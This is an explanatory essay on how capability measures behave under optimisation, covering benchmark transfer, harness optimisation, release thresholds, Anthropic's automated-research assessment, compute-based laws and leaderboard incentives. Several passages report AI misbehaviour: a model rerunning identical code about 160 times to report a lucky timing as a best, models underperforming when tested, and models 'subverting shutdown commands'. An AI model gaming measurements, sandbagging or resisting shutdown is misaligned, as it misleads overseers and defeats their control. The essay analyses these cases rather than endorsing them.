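The first two comparisons are more convincing because who gets the extra schooling depends on a birthday or a new law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas. A study of more than 100,000 men there estimated the benefit at 3.7 points per extra year of schooling.

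*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* challenges the third estimate because an earlier test score is an imperfect measure of earlier ability. Suppose two people both score 110 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. One is from a group of future graduates who average 115, and the other is from a group who leave school and average 95. Our best guess of their true scores is 115 − 0.8 × 5 = 111 and 95 + 0.8 × 15 = 107. Even if university had no effect, they would probably differ by four points on a later test, which would look like a gain of one point for each year of a four-year degree.

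Education could raise test scores without raising general ability. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 people from Scotland, most of whom had taken the same intelligence test at 11. The participants took ten more tests at about 70. The paper compared three statistical models, all of which allowed for the score at 11. In the first, education raised general ability, which raised all ten scores. In the second, it also raised a few particular skills directly. In the third, which fitted best, it acted only on particular skills. Education was linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story, but not to the other three, which tested holding digits, letters or positions in mind.

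These links are correlations, and people were not assigned to stay in school. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that how much the result matters also depends on what the general factor is. The general factor may be a single cause behind the scores, or it may emerge because separate skills help each other develop. On the second view, an education that improves seven of ten skills has made someone more able in a fairly broad sense, even if no common cause has changed.

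### Models trained to fix software

Researchers have begun to check whether training a language model on one benchmark also improves its scores on other tests. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven public models that others had trained to resolve issues like those in SWE-bench. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from one project, Django, so the researchers built three new tests from Django's code. In these, models had to write a missing piece of code from its description, finish a half-written piece, or find and repair a broken one. A fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming puzzles. If the training had made the models better programmers, or even just better at Django, the new scores should have risen too.

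The table compares each model with the one its developers started from:

| Test | Models that improved | Median change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 of 7 | +27.4 |
| Writing missing code | 6 of 7 | +2.5 |
| Finishing code | 1 of 7 | −5.0 |
| Repairing code | 1 of 7 | −6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 of 7 | −0.9 |

Of the 28 results on the other tests, 18 were worse than before and 10 were better. The paper's text reports that five models got worse on most of the tests, but its results show four. Each Django test has 359 problems, so a change of two or three points in a single model's score may be due to chance. Still, nearly all the models improved slightly at writing missing code, so "no transfer" would be a little too strong.

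Some of the losses arose because the developers had trained these models to work in many steps with tools, whereas the new tests asked for one answer in a set format. One small model's score on writing missing code fell from 52.9 to 5.9 per cent, partly because it no longer followed the format instructions. This matters to anyone who wants to use the model in another way, but it is different from losing the ability to program. Most of the other models followed the formats and still failed to improve.

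Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models themselves, separately on each of the three Django tasks, which produced six models. Each improved at the task it was trained on. On the other tests, the six models did worse in 13 comparisons and better in five. After training on about 3,000 examples of finishing code, the larger model's score rose from 60.2 to 74.7 per cent at finishing code but fell from 47.4 to 24.5 per cent at repairing code.

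### Following instructions too well

Training can transfer well to new tasks of the same type and still harm something else. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. It has only 25 types of instruction. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new types for a held-out test, IFBench, and another 29 for training. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a model each time it obeyed:

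| Test | Before | After | After, with a second reward for good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, types seen in training | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench, new types | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general quality of answers | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The score on new types of instruction rose by 19 points, which is clear near transfer. Training on a wider variety of instructions helped, and so did putting several in one request. Pyatkin and colleagues take the low IFBench scores of leading models as evidence of overfitting to IFEval. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but they also chose the new instructions to be hard, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure overfitting alone.

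The general quality of the answers fell by a third. In one example, a user asked how a flower shop should set its prices, and wanted an answer of at least 972 words that included "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The model kept repeating those five words and ignored the question. The second reward, which came from a model of human preferences, raised or lowered the reward for obedient answers according to their quality. It restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the gain on new instructions.

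### Optimising the harness

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have a program improve its harness by trial and error. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, ran three such optimisers on 12 hard command-line practice tasks and then added ten new tasks. One optimiser, GEPA, raised the agent's success rate on the original 12 tasks from 62.5 to 70.8 per cent. On all 22 tasks, the agent optimised by GEPA scored 54.5 per cent, slightly below the unoptimised agent's 56.8 per cent. GEPA had expanded the agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103, and many of the new lines were lessons about particular practice tasks.

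All three researchers work for RELAI, which makes one of the other optimisers, and they report that their company's product transferred best. But their percentages imply that in 20 attempts at the new tasks, two per task, the agent succeeded 10 times without optimisation, 7 with GEPA, 13 with RELAI's product and 14 with a rival called Meta Harness. With so few attempts, none of these differences is very reliable. RELAI's product led on the full set only because it had done better on the practice tasks. After a second round of practice on all 22 tasks, results improved with RELAI's product and GEPA but got worse with Meta Harness.

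A larger experiment supports the general doubt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, optimised harnesses for three models on 45 command-line tasks, chose the best version on another ten, and tested it on 34 that the optimiser had not seen. The average success rate was 63.2 per cent both before and after optimisation. The method did much better when it could adapt the harness to each ARC-AGI-3 game separately, raising Claude Opus 4.8's average score on the public games from 43.3 to 77.5. But the agent was scored on the same game it had been learning, so the result is evidence of adaptation within a task and little evidence of transfer to another.

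### Curiosity and novelty as rewards

Some researchers reward a broad trait itself, or a formula for it, instead of benchmark performance. Curiosity is a common choice because an agent that explores may find useful things that no one thought to reward. In a simple version, the agent predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the square of its prediction error. As it becomes familiar with a corridor, its error there falls to zero, and it no longer earns a reward for visiting.

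Rewarding an agent for its prediction error fails when the agent meets something it can never learn to predict. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. An agent that has learned the rest of its world will get its highest reward by watching the screen. Yuri Burda and colleagues showed this "noisy TV" problem in 2018 by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel, which greatly slowed its progress towards the goal.

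The same researchers found that curiosity alone, with no reward for points, was enough for an agent to make progress in many video games. Game designers usually put new scenes behind obstacles, so an agent that looks for new scenes mostly makes progress too. In follow-up work, Burda and others changed the prediction task so that the agent was no longer rewarded for seeking randomness. Their agent beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game at which earlier agents had failed. But once it had collected the points it knew how to get, it tended to stay near dangerous objects, because surviving near them was rare and therefore still new.

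Novelty search drops the goal. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved programs to steer a robot through a maze with many dead ends. Selecting the programs that ended closest to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, because the robots got stuck in dead ends near it. Selecting those that ended where few others had been solved it in 39. When the researchers opened the outer wall, the robots could keep finding new places by wandering away, and novelty search nearly always failed. Novelty had been a useful proxy in the closed maze because the walls left few ways to reach new places without getting closer to the exit.

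### Rewards for creativity and robustness

Random words score well for novelty, so a reward for creative writing also needs a constraint that rules out nonsense. Mete Ismayilzada and colleagues (2025) trained models on human preferences while giving extra weight to answers that were novel, surprising or different from others. The trained models beat GPT-4o on these traits without losing overall quality, according to both automatic measures and human judges.

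Tianjian Li and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied a score for an answer's quality by a score for how much it differed from the model's other answers. Under this reward, gibberish with a quality score of 0 earns nothing, however unusual it is. If both scores ran from 0 to 1 and were added, gibberish with a difference score of 1 would earn as much as a perfect answer that the model always gives. The method raised both quality and variety in writing. It also improved results on competition mathematics, presumably because the reward for variety made the model try more approaches.

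These results are encouraging and directly address the sameness that creativity researchers have found in models' answers. However, they cover only short texts and problems with known answers. Neither experiment carried out the ideas to see whether they worked, and the research proposals in the Stanford experiments lost their lead when they were carried out.

Training an image classifier for robustness can make it resist one kind of change without making it robust in general. Ordinary classifiers can fail when someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a classifier on images altered in this way. Its accuracy under a strong attack was 45.8 per cent, against 3.5 per cent for an ordinary classifier, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The protection applied mainly to the attack used in training,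 so the higher score measured robustness only to that kind of change. Classifiers that withstand tiny changes to every pixel are often still vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels, or to a slight rotation. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that, in a simple statistical setting, resistance to one type of change must come at the expense of resistance to another.

### Narrow targets that produced broad gains

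Training on a narrow target can still improve a broad trait, as language models show. Their basic training has a single target, the next word or part of a word, which nobody would call a measure of general capability. But predicting the next word after "47 plus 38 equals" requires addition, and other sentences require grammar, geography or a guess about what a character wants. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in tests, and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones, although nobody had trained it specifically to do arithmetic. A search of its training data found fewer than 1 per cent of the three-digit problems. It solved only about a tenth of five-digit additions.

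A second case is training with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only right answers and a required format. The model's score on mathematics competition problems that were not in its training rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Whether such gains extend beyond mathematics seems to depend on the training method. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models trained to reason and found that most of those that had improved in mathematics improved little elsewhere. They also trained one model on mathematics alone by two methods. Reinforcement learning improved its performance in other fields too, but imitating written solutions often made it worse. This may be why DeepSWE-Preview, the one of the seven SWE-bench models whose developers had relied on reinforcement learning,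 improved on three of the four other tests. However, its gains were small, and it also started from a different base model.

The third case concerns adaptability. In 2023 a team at DeepMind trained an agent in a simulated world whose rules, objects and goals could vary, and rewarded it for succeeding at whatever task came up. After training on a pool of up to 25 billion tasks, the agent could learn new ones within minutes, about as fast as people did. Agents trained on larger pools adapted better.

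### Why some targets generalise

The most obvious difference between these cases and the failures is the variety of tasks. Suppose that learning a trick for one task takes one unit of training, while learning a general skill that covers every task takes 1,000. With 12 tasks, an optimiser that favours whatever takes the least training will learn 12 tricks. With a million tasks, learning the general skill takes far less training than learning a trick for each. GEPA added about eight lines of instructions for each of its 12 practice tasks, which would be impossible for 25 billion tasks. The training figures here are invented and the real ones are unknown, so nobody can say in advance how many tasks are enough.

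The training tasks also have to differ in kind. A model trained on thousands of software issues can learn one routine for all of them. The instruction-following experiment had only a few dozen types of instruction, but these did differ in kind, and training on them helped with new types. School covers many subjects over thousands of hours, while a brain-training programme repeats a few exercises for perhaps a few dozen hours. The difference in variety could explain why only school clearly raises scores on other tests, although the difference in hours alone might be enough.

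It is also harder to score well without the skill on tasks that can be checked, such as writing proofs or programs. A false proof fails the check, and a wrong unit conversion breaks the program that relies on it. A model that has learned a bad shortcut will therefore often run into its own mistake, and may correct it without help from its trainers. The check has to be sound, as the faults in coding benchmarks show, but a model that finds a way round a well-built check has usually had to become more capable to do it. A formula for novelty gives no such protection, because an agent watching a noisy television satisfies the formula exactly and gets no sign that anything is wrong.

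The successes are only partial evidence of far transfer. Web text covers nearly every subject on which people later tested language models, and DeepMind's new tasks came from the same simulated world as the old ones. In both cases the training set was so broad that little of what the testers tried lay far outside it. A developer who can't build a training set that broad has less reason to expect the same result, and can find out only by testing the model on something left out of training.

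## Using capability measures to decide what may be built or released

Companies and governments also use capability measures to decide whether a developer may build or release a model. They usually do this with a threshold, which combines a measure, a cut-off and a consequence. For example, a company might test a model on tasks that involve breaking into computer networks, and withhold the model if it completes more than 70 per cent of them.

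A cut-off turns a noisy score into a yes-or-no decision, so some decisions will be wrong. Suppose 100 models take the hacking test. Ninety are safe and would average 65 per cent over many runs, while ten are dangerous and would average 75. Each model takes the test once, and luck moves its score with a standard deviation of five points. The table shows the errors to expect at three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Safe models withheld (of 90) | Dangerous models released (of 10) |
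|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 75 | 2 | 5 |

With a cut-off of 70, about 14 of the 23 models that the company withholds are safe. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so the best choice depends on how much harm each does. Of the three cut-offs, 65 is best if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 23 times as much harm as withholding a safe one, and 75 is best if it does less than about four times as much.

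When a high score can block a model's release, a developer that wants to release it has a reason to lower the score, whereas developers usually want to raise benchmark scores. If the rules let the developer run the test three times and report the lowest result, a dangerous model will score below a cut-off of 70 about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent on a single run. A system may also underperform when tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of its abilities than a high one.

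### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. The worry is a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more computing power.

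Earlier models failed some of Anthropic's automated research tasks, which was evidence that they were below the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, did so well that the tasks no longer provided such evidence. One task is to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work, and the model achieved a 399-fold speedup.

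Anthropic therefore began to track its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plots the scores of its record-setting models against their release dates, chooses a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. The result is

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it.

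With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the next model, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

A simplified example shows why the breakpoint matters. Suppose the best score has been rising by 15 points a year. A new model arrives two months after the previous one and gains 7.5 points instead of the expected 2.5. The pace over those two months is 45 points a year, which is 3 times the earlier pace. Over the last six months, including four months at the earlier pace, it is 25 points a year, a ratio of only 1.7. If the new model's score were off by three points either way, the two-month ratio could be between 1.8 and 4.2, and the six-month ratio between 1.3 and 2.1.

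Errors of that size are quite possible, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to determine Mythos Preview's score precisely. Anthropic dropped groups of benchmarks and models to check that the ratio was fairly stable, but still named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. The ratio also depends on the shape of the scale. An exponential version of the index would fit the scores equally well, and on that version even a steady rise in the AECI would count as acceleration.

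Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration by AI, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because AI could be making up for a slowdown with another cause, such as a shortage of new ideas. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was close to 2 or well above it, so it could not rule out acceleration.

### Why Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed

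Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, and gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive.

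The company also pointed out that the ratio is backward-looking. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this argument seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one.

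The third argument concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as without AI. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much productivity uplift.

Redwood Research offers a rough model that gives a very different answer. Let L be how many times faster the staff work. If two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, then

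pace of progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓.

When L is 4, the pace is about 1.75 times the original, and it doubles when L is about 5.3. The exponent expresses how much research speeds up when staff work faster but computing power for experiments stays the same. Redwood Research regards values from 0.3 to 0.7 as plausible. With an exponent of 0.7, a fourfold uplift would be enough to double the pace, while with 0.3 it would take an uplift of about 21. Anthropic's figure of about 40 implies an exponent of roughly 0.25. The same survey answer can therefore put the company above or below its threshold, depending on the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

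The survey answer is doubtful too. Redwood Research guesses that the true uplift was about 1.55, and criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what it asked. The wording matters because being four times faster at last week's tasks is worth much less than having every employee think, write and hold meetings four times faster. METR (2026), discussing its own survey of AI users, also warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

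Finally, Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it checked only claims of success. If it had checked other work, it might have found some contributions that were larger than people thought.

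In making the decision, Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's daily experience of the model, rather than to any of these. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its harness.

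The company published examples of failures to make this judgement easier to understand. In one, the model was asked to speed up some code and ran about 160 further experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. This is a small example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A test that recorded only the fastest time would have counted the result as an improvement, but a careful researcher would not have reported it as one.

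Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. The most consequential decision about Mythos Preview, withholding it from general release, did not come from a formal threshold. Anthropic made that decision because of the model's hacking ability, and said its scaling policy had not required it.

### The same measure later in 2026

Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos Preview. According to its system card, it was about one point above the old trend line. Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above the line, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. The Opus 4.7 result made Mythos Preview look like an exception. It did not affect the slope ratio, because the calculation includes only models that set a new record.

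Later estimates suggested that the change was lasting. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. On 5 November it reported that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased Anthropic models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

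METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that people, not AI, produced the gains in Mythos Preview.

It is hard to say whether Anthropic has now crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it looks that way. But if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling. The policy gives doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration, so people can accept every number in the report and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

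According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. By Redwood Research's formula, that would make progress about three times as fast, far more than the index shows, but METR treated the survey answers as very weak evidence.

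Outsiders can't check much of this. In a May review, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and poorly framed. METR later found that a public report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could judge this because it had also seen a private version of the report.

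Anthropic then removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

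### Training compute as a legal proxy

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than capability scores. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as President Biden's 2023 executive order did.

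For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations = 6 × parameters × words or parts of words in the training data.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), two to process the token and four to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data needs about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below all of them.

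Compute has practical advantages over test scores as a legal threshold. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so the law can apply before a dangerous model exists. No one has to agree on which benchmarks measure capability, and the model's behaviour in a test can't change the figure. Because compute is expensive, the thresholds mostly spare universities and small companies. Compute is also a cause of capability, so a developer that stays under the limit by training less will usually get a weaker model, which is what a regulator would want.

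But compute is only one cause of capability, and the others keep changing. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. The law would then not cover models as capable as those it was written to cover. A small model can also gain some of a large model's ability by training on its answers, using a fraction of the compute. Reasoning at length when answering adds ability that training compute doesn't measure, as o3's results on ARC-AGI-1 showed.

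The opposite error also becomes more common as computing power gets cheaper, because more models cross a fixed threshold, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by the middle of 2025. A developer that trains inefficiently, or trains a large model for a harmless purpose such as translation, can also cross the threshold with a model that is not especially capable.

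The European law allows for both errors. It presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue, with evidence, that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions.

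### A bill that lists forbidden traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would instead ban certain capabilities outright and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill had not left committee by early November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

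Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead includes systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Both also include any system able to disempower humanity.

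The difference between the two wordings could decide a case. Suppose regulators choose ten domains, and a system is better than people in three, equal in four and worse in three. It matches or exceeds people in seven domains, arguably a broad range, but exceeds them in only three, which is not most. The result also depends on who chooses the domains and whether "human" means an average adult or an expert. Hendrycks and colleagues had to make the same choices before scoring any model against their definition of AGI.

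The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's critical commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such characteristics and that any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

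Hacking is the easier of these two to measure, at least when a model succeeds. Anthropic reports that, in tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. This is good evidence that it can break into small, weakly defended networks. It failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, but the testers had limited how much text it could produce and regarded their results as a lower bound on its ability.

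The research trait is much harder to judge. Informed people still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, even though the company has a numerical example of it, its own index and access to all its data. The bill uses the word "greatly" and gives no number. Reason argues that the word "automate" avoids this problem, because the sponsors say that today's models can automate research, so the bill would outlaw existing systems. But METR was told that AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions. Whether that counts as automating research depends on how much of the work a system must do alone, which the listed trait doesn't specify.

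The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". A test can show that a model resisted shutdown in a given situation, but not that it never would, because whether it resists depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do. The phrase "could lead to" has no obvious test, since nearly any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence.

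Vague terms matter more when the penalties are severe. People who break the law, whether deliberately or recklessly, could face up to 20 years in prison. This could discourage developers from looking for a forbidden trait, because a positive result would be evidence against them. The recklessness standard limits this problem, since ignoring an obvious risk could itself be a crime. But a developer and a court may disagree about which risks were obvious.

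### Fixed thresholds and expert judgement

A fixed threshold is hard to reinterpret once the result is in. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, the slope ratios ranged from just under 2 to more than 4, and the company used its own judgement to override the warning. Later evidence suggests this judgement may well have been right. However, a company that wanted to keep training its models would have had a reason to reach the same conclusion even with worse evidence, and outsiders could not have told the difference.

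Judgement can use information that a score leaves out. People who worked with Mythos Preview noticed that it reran identical code to get a lucky result, and interviews can suggest why a trend has changed, which the trend line doesn't show. Even a rigid rule based on the slope ratio would have required judgement, because its result would have depended on which breakpoint someone chose.

One way to use both is to select models for closer examination with a cheap test and a fixed cut-off, then let people decide what happens to them. A false alarm then leads only to an examination, so the cut-off can be low. In the example of 100 models, a cut-off of 65 would send about 55 for examination, including nearly all of the dangerous ones. If the examiners judge nine in ten correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the first test, the company would withhold four or five safe models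 and release about one dangerous one. With the single cut-off of 70, it would withhold 14 safe models and release 1.6 dangerous ones.

The European law already resembles this arrangement, with compute as the first stage. The arrangement's success depends on who carries out the second stage. Anthropic's staff knew the most about Mythos Preview but had a stake in the result. METR had less of a stake and had unusual access, but Anthropic controlled what it could publish, so the public still has to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

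## Keeping a measure informative once people optimise for it

Suppose every developer prepares its models for a popular test, and every model gains ten points without becoming more capable. The scores are all too high, but the models are still in the right order. Much of the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's work builds on the idea that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores shouldn't be trusted. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable.

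### Scores that fell while the order held

The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their systems against the same test images for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built a new test by repeating the original procedure. It used 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and crowd workers checked the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the original, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

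The order of the models hardly changed. New accuracy followed old accuracy along a line:

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2.

A model that scored 80 per cent on the old test would score 68.6 on the new one, and a model that scored 60 would score 46.4, so the better model's lead would grow from 20 points to 22. If years of tuning had caused the drop in accuracy, the later models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest new photographs. They concluded that the new images were a little harder and that reusing the old test had done little damage.

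Rankings were less stable among models with nearly equal scores. The model in fourth place moved up to first and the original winner dropped to third, although both scored 72.2 per cent on the new test.

ImageNet supplied its own training images, but developers of language models choose their own training data, so one model may be much better prepared for a test than another. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this kind of preparation from contamination. A developer who adds school mathematics to the training data distorts comparisons with models that had less practice, even without leaking any answers or breaking any rule. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) compares such a model to a weak student who has crammed for an exam.

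### Making every model cram

If unequal preparation is the problem, testers can equalise it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained each of 61 downloadable models on the practice data for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

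| Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Benchmarks with skill at predicting new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Equal training halved the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders, from 24 per cent (τ = 0.52) to 12 per cent (τ = 0.76). It also raised the first principal component's share of the variance from 70 to 86 per cent, so some of what looked like separate abilities in these models probably came from unequal training.

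Zhang and colleagues found that, among models that had not been through instruction tuning, how well a model predicted text from 2025 before any extra training was a good guide to its benchmark rank afterwards (τ = 0.78). This is evidence against the idea that the extra training simply made the models alike. The relationship was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any two tests will rank models similarly across a spread that wide. That spread can't explain the improvement, because the same models were tested before and after. But a model's place in the shared ranking also rises with the computing power used to train it, so the ranking may largely reflect size, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would separate leading models of similar strength.

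The method requires a lot of training, and this experiment needed 1,464 trained models. Many newer benchmarks have no practice data, and some companies don't readily let outsiders train their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for practice data by training on one sample question and then on the test questions themselves, and reports a similar gain in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks. Equal training shows how good a model could become after adaptation, so a buyer who plans to use the model as sold still needs the direct score.

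### Taking away the reason to cram

Equal training might also discourage developers from preparing for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats a leaderboard as a game in which developers spend resources on test-specific training and earn a reward based on their rank.

Suppose A's model is slightly better than B's, the reward for first place is worth 1,000 training steps, and B can overtake A with 18 steps. B trains, and A trains a little more to get the lead back. This goes on until winning costs B more than it is worth. B then saves money by stopping, so A has no reason to continue either, and B can once again overtake with 18 steps. No pair of choices is stable, which means that the game has no Nash equilibrium (in pure strategies). Chen and colleagues prove that a stable outcome exists only if, for every two neighbours on the leaderboard,

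cost of overtaking ≥ reward for moving up one place.

In that case nobody does any extra training, and the ranking follows the models' real quality.

After equal training, a model needs more extra steps to overtake another because practice has diminishing returns. In the fitted curve, the score (on a suitable scale) rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, so after 3,000 steps the next step adds about 1/2,000 as much as the first did. For five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on a common-sense test, the smallest number of extra steps that would change the ranking rose from 18 to 384,668 after equal training. The second figure comes from extending curves fitted to 3,000 steps, so it can't be taken literally. But even a tenth as many steps would be far more than a reward worth 1,000 steps would justify.

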